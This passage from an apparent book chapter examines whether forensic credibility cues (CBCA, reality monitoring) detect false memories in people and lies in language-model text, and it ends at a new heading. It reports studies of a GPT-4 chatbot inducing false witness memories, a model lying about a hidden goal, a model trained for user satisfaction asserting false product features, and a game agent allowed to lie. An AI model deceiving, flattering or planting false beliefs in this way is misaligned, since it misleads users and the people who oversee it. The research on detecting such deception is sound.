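Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues ran a second experiment that added deliberate fabrication and used recent events. Seventy-six students spent 15 seconds on each of 23 tasks, such as sticking pins in a small scarecrow or taking pictures of unusual animals. A week later an interviewer asked each student to describe three tasks. The student had done the first. The interviewer falsely claimed to have seen the student do the second on video. The interviewer admitted that the student had not done the third and asked them to pretend they had.

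A judge decided that 32 students had a partial memory of the suggested task and 19 had a full one. The table shows their average CBCA totals, which for full memories are sums of the averages for each criterion.

| Memory of the suggested task | True | Suggested | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (32 students) | 12.0 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Full (19 students) | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.3 |

For partial memories, true and suggested accounts differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, enough to classify roughly two thirds of the accounts correctly. The suggested accounts were less coherent and less detailed. For full memories, none of the differences in total score was reliable, including the one between true accounts and lies. The study was a poor test of CBCA as a lie detector, because the students always told the lie last, after practising on the other tasks, and had no incentive to be convincing.

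The evidence that CBCA fails specifically for full memories is weaker than the averages suggest. Neither experiment found a statistically reliable difference between the full and partial groups in how well the scores separated true accounts from suggested ones. Each full group had about 20 people, so a moderate difference between true and suggested accounts within it could easily have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, the judge classified a memory as full partly because the student reported details, which also tends to raise the CBCA score. Full memories still matter because witnesses who claim to remember an event clearly are the ones most likely to give evidence in court.

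In *An architectual mind*, the dissertation behind a 1999 paper with Yuille and Lehman, Stephen Porter compared the same three kinds of account using much more serious events. He interviewed 77 people three times, a week apart. Their parents had reported which of six kinds of frightening event, such as an animal attack or a bad accident, had happened to their child between the ages of 4 and 10. Interviewers asked about one real event and one false one. For the false event, they used encouragement and guided imagery, and asked participants to try to remember it every day. At the end, they offered participants money for making up a third event convincingly.

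Twenty people (26%) came to report a complete memory of the false event, and another 30% reported parts of it. The implanted memories were less vivid and detailed than the other accounts, and participants were less confident in them, but the sensory content was similar. The lies were vivid, detailed and confident, though participants repeated details more and admitted fewer gaps than when they described real memories. So the lies resembled true accounts more than the false memories did in some ways, and less in others.

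Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues describe the 1999 paper differently, saying that the suggested accounts contained as many details as the true ones but were less coherent. The two descriptions can't both be right about the amount of detail, unless the dissertation and the paper analysed it differently. Porter's raters also used criteria from several methods, only a few of them from CBCA, so the experiment does not test CBCA directly.

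Results for children are similar. Erdmann, Volbert and Böhm (2004) repeatedly suggested false events to first graders. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues report that six CBCA criteria separated true from suggested accounts at the first interview, but only four did at the fifth. In *Differentiating between children's true and false memories using reality monitoring criteria*, Otgaar, Candel and colleagues had two judges rate 190 transcripts. The reality monitoring criteria as a whole did not distinguish true from false memories, although the true ones contained more visual detail.

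People can even form false memories of committing crimes. In *Constructing rich false memories of committing crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) falsely told students that they had committed an assault or a theft as teenagers, then interviewed them three times using highly suggestive methods. The resulting accounts had the same kinds of complex descriptive and sensory detail as true ones. Shaw and Porter counted 70% of the students in the crime group as having false memories, but a reanalysis that Drouin and colleagues describe lowered this to between 26% and 30%. It classed many of the others as having accepted the story or pictured it without remembering it. If so, someone may give a detailed account of an event before having any memory of it.

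Untrained observers also struggle. Murphy and colleagues showed 1,006 mock jurors extracts about getting lost in the mall, and the jurors judged the false accounts to be memories 39% of the time.

These experiments describe average differences between groups, and none gives a tested error rate for deciding whether an individual witness has a false memory. Coherence seems the most promising sign, but the results for it are inconsistent. Among people with full memories, logical structure was clearly lower in suggested accounts of the scarecrow and similar tasks (0.89 against 1.55), but almost the same in accounts of the Slime prank. An examiner who treated a disjointed account as a sign of suggestion would also penalize witnesses for a lack of order that counts toward credibility in CBCA, under the criterion of unstructured production.

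### A high score rules out only one explanation

Renate Volbert and Max Steller argued in 2014 that content criteria test only the hypothesis that the speaker is lying. If an account is too rich for the witness to have made up, the examiner can reject that hypothesis. The examiner can't reject suggestion this way, because a person who has imagined an event for weeks doesn't need to make up the account during the interview. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues agree that their results don't show that CBCA fails at its purpose, which is to separate truth tellers from liars.

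For the boy, then, a score of 23 is no better evidence against a false memory than a score of 10, and a low score wouldn't prove that his memory is false.

A lie can also become a false memory over time. *How internal and external influences can yield similar memory effects* reviews experiments in which people who fabricated a story later developed false memories. A boy who blamed his boss to avoid trouble about the missing twenty pounds might, after many retellings, come to remember the shove. If an examiner interviewed him after that, he would have nothing to hide, because he would believe his own account.

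### Reconstructing the history of a statement

To test for suggestion, examiners work backwards from the current statement to the first time anyone mentioned the event. They ask who was present, what those people already believed, exactly what they asked, and what the witness replied. Messages, diaries, school or medical notes and recordings of earlier interviews are better evidence than people's memories of these conversations, since a worried parent may not remember which questions were leading.

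The table shows a made-up history for the boy.

| When | Who asked, and how | What the boy said |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday evening | A friend asked what had happened to his elbow | He banged it on the pump stand |
| Sunday | His mother asked whether the owner had done it | He didn't think so |
| Wednesday | His mother asked him to close his eyes and picture the owner coming towards him | The owner might have pushed past him |
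| The next Monday | A police officer asked an open question | The owner shoved him, and looked frightened |

The officer asked a good question, but too late. The mother's question had first introduced the idea that the owner was responsible, and the boy's account moved towards it over the following week. Good interviewing at the end can't undo this, as Erdmann and her colleagues indicate in the title of their paper, *Children report suggested events even when interviewed in a non-suggestive manner*.

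If the boy had told his friend on Saturday that the owner had shoved him, before any adult suggested it, his mother's questions could not have created the accusation. They might still have added details, so the examiner would give more weight to what he told his friend than to the fuller account he gave the police.

A change in an account is not by itself a sign of suggestion. In the experiment by Hyman and colleagues, recall of true events rose from 88.7% to 95.1% over three interviews. A witness may remember more on a second attempt or trust the interviewer more. The examiner therefore checks whether the new material follows what someone else had proposed. An account that appears suddenly may still come from suggestion. In Porter's experiment, 35% of the people who formed false memories did so in the first interview.

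Research doesn't support treating details that nobody suggested as proof of experience. In one study, people saw a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot air balloon. By the third interview, some described surroundings and feelings that the photograph did not show. The boy could likewise have imagined the owner's frightened face even if nobody had ever mentioned it to him.

Even a clear history of suggestion shows only that a false memory could have formed. Suppose 100 boys went through the same week of questioning, and the owner had shoved 50 of them. If all 50 report the shove, and 30% of the others come to falsely remember one, there will be 65 accusations, 50 of them (77%) true. A court that dismissed all 65 would be wrong about most of them, but the examiner would have no reliable way to pick out the 15 false ones. The 30% comes from experiments on implanted childhood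 memories, and the rate could be quite different for a teenager remembering a recent event.

### Chatbots as suggestive interviewers

A suggestion can also come from a language model. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent film of an armed robbery, then assigned 50 to each of four conditions. The first group answered no questions at this stage. The second completed a written survey of 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A chatbot with a fixed script asked the third group the same questions.

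The fourth group got the questions from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and also commented on their answers. Chan and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to confirm wrong answers to the misleading questions and add supporting detail. When someone agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces.

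Everyone then answered questions about the film, and again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five misleading points that people in each group accepted as true.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced reliably more false memories than the survey or the scripted chatbot. The 36.4% figure is the average score per person, 1.82 out of five points, not the share of people who had a false memory. After a week, the gap between the GPT-4 chatbot and the survey had shrunk by about half because errors increased in the survey group.

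This early experiment had no group with a human interviewer, so it does not show that a chatbot is more suggestive than a police officer who confirms the same wrong answers. The most likely cause of the false memories is the false confirmation, which earlier research had already found to increase them with human interviewers. The experiment counted a "yes" on a seven-point scale as a false memory. Nobody asked participants for a full account, so there was no statement to score with content criteria.

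Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but a related one had a similar result. In that experiment, 180 people read an article, then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the summary or chatbot could be honest or misleading. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading chatbot had the strongest effect on false memories and also lowered people's confidence in what they remembered correctly. The related experiment tested only immediate recall.

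Chatbots with different instructions can help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot gave more detailed and accurate accounts in an interview a week later. The benefit was similar when the first account was given to a person. Results with children are mixed. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children recalled a staged event more accurately when language models, rather than people, had built rapport with them. But when the models wrote their own questions about the event, they used fewer of the recommended open prompts than trained interviewers did, according to HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing*.

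A chatbot can at least keep a complete record of what it asked, while examiners rarely have such a record of family conversations. One participant in the robbery experiment told the chatbot that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. None did, but the chatbot replied that the participant's answer did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it. An examiner with the log could trace the tattoo to the question that introduced it.

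## Why experience-based cues presuppose an author who was there

A witness with a false memory still has real experiences to draw on. The boy in the bicycle shop knew the sound of the bell because he had worked there. A language model that writes in the first person has no such experiences. Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, asked ChatGPT for positive hotel reviews. In one, it described the bed as comfortable and wrote, "I slept like a baby every night". A satisfied guest could have written that from memory, or a dishonest reviewer could have invented it. To the extent that content analysis works, it does so because those two people are in different positions, and ChatGPT is in neither position.

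### The argument from causes

1. A content cue is evidence about truth only if something makes it more common, or less common, in true accounts than in false ones.
2. In people the main causes are the memory of a real event, the effort of inventing one, and the liar's wish to avoid exposure or suspicion.
3. A language model that writes "I stayed at the hotel" has no trace of a stay. It generates true and false sentences by the same procedure, so invention takes no extra effort. It has no fraud charge to fear.
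4. The model can still produce the cues, because its training text includes many accounts by people who did stay in hotels.
5. The detail in its text therefore depends on the prompt and the training, whether or not the story is true.
6. So a high score for detail is no evidence that a model's story is true, and a low score is no evidence that it is false, unless some other cause links the cue to truth in machine text.

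Velutharambath and colleagues report that people speaking in a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts that resemble lies, even when they are telling the truth. The lack of detail comes from the extra effort of using the language, so it no longer points to lying.

The hotel reviews show that a prompt can directly determine content. Giorgi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for positive reviews of 120 words, and the results averaged about 137. They also chose settings they expected to make the writing more varied. If a rater gave ChatGPT credit for length or enthusiasm, the score would reflect the researchers' instructions.

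An effect size compares true statements with false ones, but a language model cannot write a true account of a personal experience, such as having stayed in a hotel. Comparing its hotel reviews with guests' reviews could only help researchers identify the author, not separate the model's true statements from its false ones.

The argument applies to text that a model writes without a source for the events. If a user supplies notes on a real stay, the details may come from the user's memory. If the model acted as an agent, for example by booking the room, there may be a log to compare with its report.

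### The main cues and their causes

The table applies the argument to cues from CBCA, reality monitoring (RM) and the verifiability approach (VA). The last two columns are inferred from how models generate text, not measured.

| Cue | Cause in people | Counterpart in a model | What the cue shows in machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail (RM) | Perception leaves traces of sights and sounds | None for a stay or a theft | How people usually describe such scenes, or a request for vivid writing |
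| Time and place (RM, CBCA) | People remember events in a setting | None, unless the user supplies the setting | Facts from the prompt, or a typical setting |
| Signs of thinking (RM) | Imagining an event leaves traces of thought | Some models write out their reasoning, for true and false answers alike | How developers trained the model to answer |
| Quantity of details (CBCA) | Memory supplies details, while invention takes effort | Invention takes no extra effort | The length and style that the user asked for |
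| Unstructured production (CBCA) | Memories come back out of order | None, though a model can imitate it | The style of the request |
| Reproduction of conversation (CBCA) | The witness heard the words | Only for words in text that the model has received | A quotation from that text, or invented dialogue |
| Unexpected complications (CBCA) | Liars seldom think of adding them | None | Storytelling habits in the training text |
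| Spontaneous corrections (CBCA) | People remember more as they talk, and liars avoid looking unsure | Partial: a model can revise an earlier answer | A real revision, or an imitation of natural speech |
| Admitting lack of memory (CBCA) | Honest people have gaps, and liars avoid admitting any | Partial: a model can learn to state uncertainty about facts | Caution from training, or imitation |
| Self-deprecation (CBCA) | Liars protect their image | None, unless training rewards a good impression | The character that the prompt describes |
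| Verifiable details (VA) | Liars fear a check | None, unless training penalises false details | Something to check, which may turn out to be false |

Cues that have partial counterparts in language models need careful interpretation. A model that corrects its own arithmetic has revised an answer, but if it writes "This was about three. No, later" in a story about a café, it is imitating how witnesses talk.

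Verifiable details are still useful in text written by a language model, because someone can look them up. But the theory that liars avoid such details does not apply to that text. In the game-theory model of Ioannidis and colleagues, only the effort of inventing details and the risk of a penalty can make a guilty suspect prefer to stay vague. If both are zero, a precise lie is worth trying whenever a check might fail to expose it.

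Developers could change this by penalising false details heavily enough during training. Vagueness might then become a sign of falsehood in machine text, but only if something inside the model distinguishes its false details from its true ones.

### Training text as second-hand memory

A person who had read every review of a hotel could describe it well without visiting. Similarly, a model that learned from the reviews of thousands of real guests may correctly mention a slow lift or a view of the river. A defender of the cues could reply that the training text preserves real experience, but that experience is the guests' and doesn't show that the author of the new description was there.

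An accurate remark about the lift does not show that the author rode in it, though the point about facts is fair. Gancedo and colleagues' objection to reality monitoring is stronger here, because a model's description may combine the perceptions of many guests at several hotels. The description may also include the slow lift when the hotel has no lift, and it can be just as vivid.

Anyone who argues that these cues work on text written by language models would have to show that, given equivalent prompts, models write more sensory or contextual detail about real events than about invented ones of the same kind. They would also have to show that the difference comes from witnesses' accounts, not just from the larger amount of text about well-known events.

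It would help if models kept track of where their information came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models with word pairs. For each pair, the model either copied a second word that the researchers supplied or made one up, and was then asked which it had done. When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time, because the answer was still in the text just before the question. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, attributing the rest of their own words to the researchers.

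Ranjan and colleagues think the models' better result on supplied words fits Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceived events leave richer memory traces. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "supplied", since most could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. One of the larger models, Llama 3.3, did much better, and newer models might do better still. But the test only measures whether a model can tell its own words from the user's, and neither source is an experience.

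*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's internal state with and without a supplied document to detect whether that document was in the training text. Such a test might help show that a detail came from training and not from the user's document, but a detail learned from training text is still not a memory of a stay.

### Internal signs of falsehood

Models may nevertheless represent internally whether a claim is true. If they do, lying could change the text they produce, as effort and fear change what people say when they lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) identifies model components and patterns of internal activity that contribute to lying.

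*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given only one of them that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. A probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, separated the two almost perfectly.

The result supports the idea that models carry internal signs of lying, but it counts against content analysis. The same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other, so an analyst who had only the words could not have identified the lie.

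For content cues to work, the internal difference between lying and telling the truth would have to change the wording in similar ways across topics and kinds of lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that any detector needs a consistent mechanism to work on new cases. Questioning people works, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to be under stress. Smith and colleagues contrast this with an imaginary program that looks up a stored answer to every question. An observer might call some of the answers lies, but the program would store them in the same way as the others. Real models are not lookup tables, so experiments are needed to find out whether their lies share a mechanism.

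### Learning new cues from examples

Researchers could also ignore the human causes, collect honest and dishonest statements from models, and use software to find differences between them. The argument from causes doesn't rule this out, because training might create other regularities. For instance, a model might give shorter answers when it makes claims that it represents as false.

The researchers would first need statements they could confidently label as lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are missing. In one widely used test, the prompt describes the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Under the test's scoring rules, this answer would count as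 dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, because it seemed to treat the prompt as a writing exercise. Software trained on such examples might learn to recognise fiction rather than lies.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think the prompt may have changed its beliefs about itself, in which case its answers were not lies. Other false answers may be reflexes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

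Even with good labels, the new cues would have to predict lies on topics and by models that weren't used to find them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that some detectors failed on role-play and some picked up spurious correlations, much like the shortcuts in the older collections of hotel reviews. The cues would also have to keep working after retraining. Human memory works much as it did when Undeutsch was writing, but developers often replace their models, and each version may write differently.

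### False, indifferent or deceptive

Researchers disagree about what to call a model's account of a hotel stay that never happened. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews and news headlines with human ones. The title of their paper on the hotel reviews, published that September in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*, contrasted "inherently false" AI communication with "intentionally false" human communication. A chatbot cannot stay at a hotel, so its claim to have stayed at one is false regardless of intent. Giorgi and colleagues go further, calling such reviews inherently deceptive because they mislead the reader.

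The word "false" fits the claim of a stay but may not fit the rest of the review, since the hotel may really be near the river. "Deceptive" fits less well, because Giorgi and colleagues asked for the reviews and knew what they were getting. A hotel manager who posts one on a travel site as a guest's opinion does deceive its readers.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They used the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech or text that someone produces without caring whether it is true. They think it hardly matters whether a model has intentions, because a model without them does not intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from being designed to produce convincing text. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the three call mere indifference "soft" bullshit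 and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker also misleads the audience about his or her own motives.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in the rewards that shape a system, which allows for "bullshit without bullshitter". *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a reply to the Glasgow paper in Times Higher Education, objects that the charge misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and stresses that Frankfurt's project was a moral one.

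Liang and colleagues made indifference measurable. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives to a statement and whether it then asserts that statement. The index is near 0 for a model that asserts what it rates as probable. It is also near 0 for one that regularly asserts the opposite, because a consistent liar follows the truth as closely as an honest speaker does. It is near 1 when a model's assertions have little to do with its own estimates.

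In their experiment, a small model, Llama-3-8b, helped users choose products. Before extra training, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable. After training that rewarded user satisfaction, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%, and the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, though not much more confused about them.

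If training can change indifference this much, language models can differ in how indifferent they are. The figures come from a small, older model that learned to please users immediately, so they do not measure how indifferent current models are.

Others use the word deception only for cases with an aim. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that critics find the traditional definition, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad because it includes accidents. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes meets this definition, but a stick insect that fools predators does not, because it isn't attempting anything. By this standard, ChatGPT did not deceive anyone when it wrote a review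 on request. An agent that claimed to have run tests so that a user would approve its work might qualify, but an observer would first have to rule out that the claim was simply a habit from training.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids the question of intent by using a definition from research on animal behaviour. It treats deception as a misrepresentation that can influence what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and distinguishes it from hallucination.

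For content analysis, whether a system aims to deceive matters more than whether its statement is false. A system that aims to create a false belief might favour some details over others, and this selection could be a new cause of cues. Falsehood alone does not provide such a cause, and indifference to truth makes one less likely.

### Hallucination and false memory

When a model summarizes a police report and adds an umbrella that the report doesn't mention, the hallucination resembles a false memory more than a lie. Shao (2025) points out in *Beyond Misinformation* that hallucinations lack the intent researchers usually look for in human misinformation.

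Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". In psychiatry, a patient who confabulates produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", the term doesn't suggest sensory experience, which models may not have. They also argue that people and models fill gaps in a similar way, by making a coherent story out of too little information.

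To test this, they had a program rate how story-like the replies in three collections of dialogue were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies with hallucinations scored higher on average in all three. However, people wrote the replies in the largest collection, and another mixed human replies with those of older models. In the third, ChatGPT's hallucinated replies averaged 0.655 and the correct ones 0.638. This is an effect size (d) of about 0.11, enough to sort only 52% of replies correctly as hallucinated or not, so the evidence that ChatGPT becomes more story-like when it hallucinates is weak.

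The two errors are similar, but the boy's comes from a false memory, which belongs to one person and can last for years. He may still remember the shove next month, along with real memories of the shop. A model that adds an umbrella to one summary may leave it out when the user asks again, because it generates words partly at random. No trace of the first attempt remains unless the summary is still in the conversation or the system has saved it.

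The causes also differ. Related ideas encourage false memories in people, so someone who hears "bed", "rest" and "dream" may later remember hearing "sleep". Ranjan and colleagues found almost the reverse in their first experiment with models. The models copied a supplied word slightly more accurately when it was related to the first word of the pair.

An examiner who suspects that the boy has a false memory looks for what he told his friend on Saturday evening, before his mother began asking questions. An investigator who suspects a hallucination can sometimes read the whole prompt, the conversation and every document the user supplied, and find out whether the umbrella came from any of them. But an earlier account from the model would be no closer to the theft, because the model never had a memory of it that anyone could contaminate.

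## Content cues measured in text written by models

If the argument from causes is right, content cues should not separate a model's true statements from its false ones, unless training has created some new link between wording and truth. Studies of "deceptive" machine text could test this, but they make three different comparisons:

- authorship: a model's texts against people's texts, such as ChatGPT's hotel reviews against guests' reviews
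- accuracy: a model's false statements against its true ones, whatever caused the errors
- honesty: statements meant to mislead against honest statements from the same model

An authorship comparison can show who wrote a text, but not whether the text is a lie. The other two comparisons differ from each other because a model's false statement may be only a mistake. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, counts a model as deceptive only if it deliberately promotes a belief it considers false.

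### Machine reviews against human reviews

The early results concern authorship. Markowitz and colleagues found that, in 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines, ChatGPT's texts were more emotional, more analytic in style and harder to read than people's, and contained more adjectives. Classifying texts as human or machine by such features was correct 66% to 86% of the time.

Giorgi and colleagues used three groups of 400 reviews, all about the same 20 Chicago hotels: genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, false reviews by people who had not stayed at the hotels, and reviews by ChatGPT. Software trained mostly on social media posts estimated 13 traits of each review's author, including age, gender, empathy and five dimensions of personality. A statistical model then used these estimates to separate the groups. The last column of the table shows each AUC converted into accuracy on single reviews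 with the formulas given earlier.

| Groups compared | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and genuine human reviews | 0.966 | 90% |
| ChatGPT and false human reviews | 0.925 | 85% |
| Genuine and false human reviews | 0.678 | 63% |

Only the bottom row compares honest writers with dishonest ones, and its accuracy is typical for this field. The middle row shows most clearly that the high figures reflect differences in authorship. ChatGPT's reviews and the false human reviews both describe stays that never happened, so a method that detected false reviews should have had trouble telling them apart, but it was right about 85% of the time. ChatGPT's reviews were distinguishable mainly because the estimated traits varied less across them than they did among people.

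On 11 of the 13 traits, ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the false human reviews than to the genuine ones. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whether a person or a model writes it. But the people who wrote false reviews were answering the same request as ChatGPT, while the TripAdvisor guests wrote of their own accord, and that difference alone could explain why the two sets of false reviews were similar. The authorship signal also depends on the model. When Giorgi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 20 reviews at a time, the estimated ages and genders of its "authors" did not differ reliably from those of real guests.

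Accuracy was even higher in a larger study, *MAiDE-up*. Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) collected 10,000 Booking.com reviews in ten languages and had GPT-4 write another 10,000 in the same languages. A language model trained on 16,000 of these reviews classified 94.8% of the rest correctly. With only 200 training reviews, accuracy fell to 76.6%. Native speakers who judged 200 reviews were right 71.5% of the time.

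Ignat and colleagues measured descriptiveness, the feature closest to a content cue, as the share of words that were adjectives. In English, adjectives made up 15.5% of GPT-4's words and 13.7% of the guests'. GPT-4 used more adjectives in eight of the ten languages, but German guests used more than GPT-4, and in Korean there was no reliable difference. Descriptiveness alone gave an accuracy of about 58% to 61%.

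Ignat and colleagues treat adjectives as a marker of deceit and cite Johnson and Raye's 1981 paper on reality monitoring, although the theory in that paper predicts more sensory detail in memories of real events. Adjectives are also a poor measure of sensory detail. In two examples printed side by side, a Booking.com guest complained that a room smelled of cigarettes and had mould in the bathroom, while GPT-4 wrote that the rooms were not clean and the food was below average. A reality monitoring coder would count the smell and mould as sensory details, but a count of adjectives would miss both.

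*MAiDE-up* contains no false reviews by people and no reviews that GPT-4 based on a real guest's notes, so the reviews written by people are always the ones about real stays. If a hotel gave GPT-4 its own records and asked for a description of the lift and the breakfast hours, every statement in the description could be true, but software trained on these reviews might still flag it as fake because of its style. Ignat and colleagues partly shaped the style of the GPT-4 reviews by instructing the model to keep its tone and sentence structure consistent.

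Untrained readers use personal content to guess authorship, and it misleads them. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions from dating, job and holiday-rental profiles were written by a person or a model. In the main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Many took family stories and life experiences as signs of a human author, but references to family and the use of "I" were about as common in the machine profiles. When the researchers selected machine profiles for features that readers associate with people, readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. The models were early ones, but they could already produce the personal details that readers trust.

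### False answers against true ones

The forensic methods predict that true statements will be richer than false ones, but Sui and colleagues found higher narrativity (likeness to a story) in hallucinated replies. They scored narrativity with software trained on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. The table gives the average scores in all three collections of dialogue, with effect sizes (d) calculated from them. A positive d means that hallucinated replies were more story-like.

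| Collection | Author of the replies | Hallucinated | True | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 61% |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 60% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, at least for the hallucinated replies | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 52% |

Several CBCA criteria, such as contextual embedding and reported conversation, also make a text more like a story, so a CBCA rater would probably favour the hallucinated replies. However, narrativity is not itself a forensic criterion, and one study of text written by people found a similar pattern. In Hippocorpus, imagined stories flowed more predictably from sentence to sentence than recalled ones. Sui and colleagues also found that story-like replies were more coherent, but narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence.

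None of the three collections compares one model's errors with the same model's correct answers. In HaluEval, Sui and colleagues attribute the hallucinated replies to ChatGPT but describe the correct ones only as their "ground-truth" counterparts, so the small difference there may partly reflect who wrote the replies. Some replies labelled as hallucinated may also be true. For example, a reply to a question about a city could include a true anecdote about living there that the source does not contain.

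Longer answers may also be more likely to be wrong, contrary to the forensic expectation. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers from the language model Mistral tended to be longer than correct ones and varied more in length. Length alone often detected errors as well as more elaborate methods did. Longer texts usually contain more details, so a CBCA rater scoring Mistral's answers for quantity of details would probably have rated the wrong ones higher.

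For the verifiability approach, the nearest evidence concerns names, places and dates. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that researchers have used software that finds such items as a substitute for counting verifiable details. Their own experiment concerns rewritten human statements. In biographies written by ChatGPT, *HalluEntity* (2025) found that the rate of hallucination often exceeded 30% for named items, compared with 18.2% for everything else.

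People's names were an exception, at 13.4%, probably because the prompts had supplied the name of each biography's subject. This fits the argument from causes. The model was usually right about details it copied from its prompt and wrong more often about details it had to supply from its training, although both kinds look equally checkable.

These rates compare parts of a text rather than whole texts, so a biography full of dates could still be more accurate overall than a vague one. Annotators can also catch a wrong date more easily than a wrong generality. Even so, given these figures, a name or date in machine text can't be treated as a sign of truth before someone has looked it up.

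### A model told it may lie against a model told to be truthful

To compare honest with dishonest text, researchers need a model that sometimes tries to mislead, and they have mostly used games to get one. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game with two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one scenario, one of the agents has sent an insulting message from a science festival's email account, and the player has to work out which. Both agents had the public facts and instructions to avoid being shut off. The prompt told one agent always to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie. The player could ask each agent four questions.

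Visitors to a science festival in Italy completed 415 games over three days and identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of them. Candussio and colleagues then compared 2,269 answers by role.

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Share of answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
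| Questions | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

All the differences except the one in ellipses were statistically reliable, but the test exaggerates the certainty because it treated answers from the same game as independent. A simple statistical model using these markers picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. By the earlier formulas, that accuracy in choosing between two agents corresponds to roughly 69% when agents are judged one at a time. Questions put back to the player were the most useful marker. Word count was the weakest, though always picking the agent with fewer words would still have been right 60.8% of the time.

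The list of hedges includes the Italian for "I don't remember" and "I'm not sure", so the result contradicts CBCA's treatment of such phrases and fits SCAN's. But labeling every hedged answer deceptive and every other answer truthful would have been correct for only about 57% of answers.

The prompts may explain much of the difference. In all three scenarios, the deceptive agent had instructions to divert the conversation if the player asked about the crime or the time it happened. Asking a question back is an obvious way to do that, so the best marker may reflect this instruction rather than a habit that accompanies lying. A model that chose to deceive someone without such an instruction might behave differently.

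Another limit is that the labels record each agent's role, not whether each answer was true. The deceptive agent was allowed to tell the truth, but its accurate answers were still labeled deceptive. All the data come from one 2025 model, in Italian, in three invented stories.

The email scenario resembles a police interview in one respect. The truthful agent was given an alibi in its prompt (routine system checks) and could draw on it much as an honest suspect draws on memory, while the deceptive agent had to invent one. That difference might well have affected how much detail each agent gave, but nobody counted sensory details, complications or verifiable details.

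Candussio and colleagues think the signal lay in how the agents spoke rather than what they claimed. Players who asked about specific facts were right in 52.8% of games, compared with 59.5% for those who did not. Both agents knew the same public facts, so such questions were unlikely to expose a contradiction. The study measured only style, so it could not have found any signal in the content.

### Wolves, impostors and a misleading word

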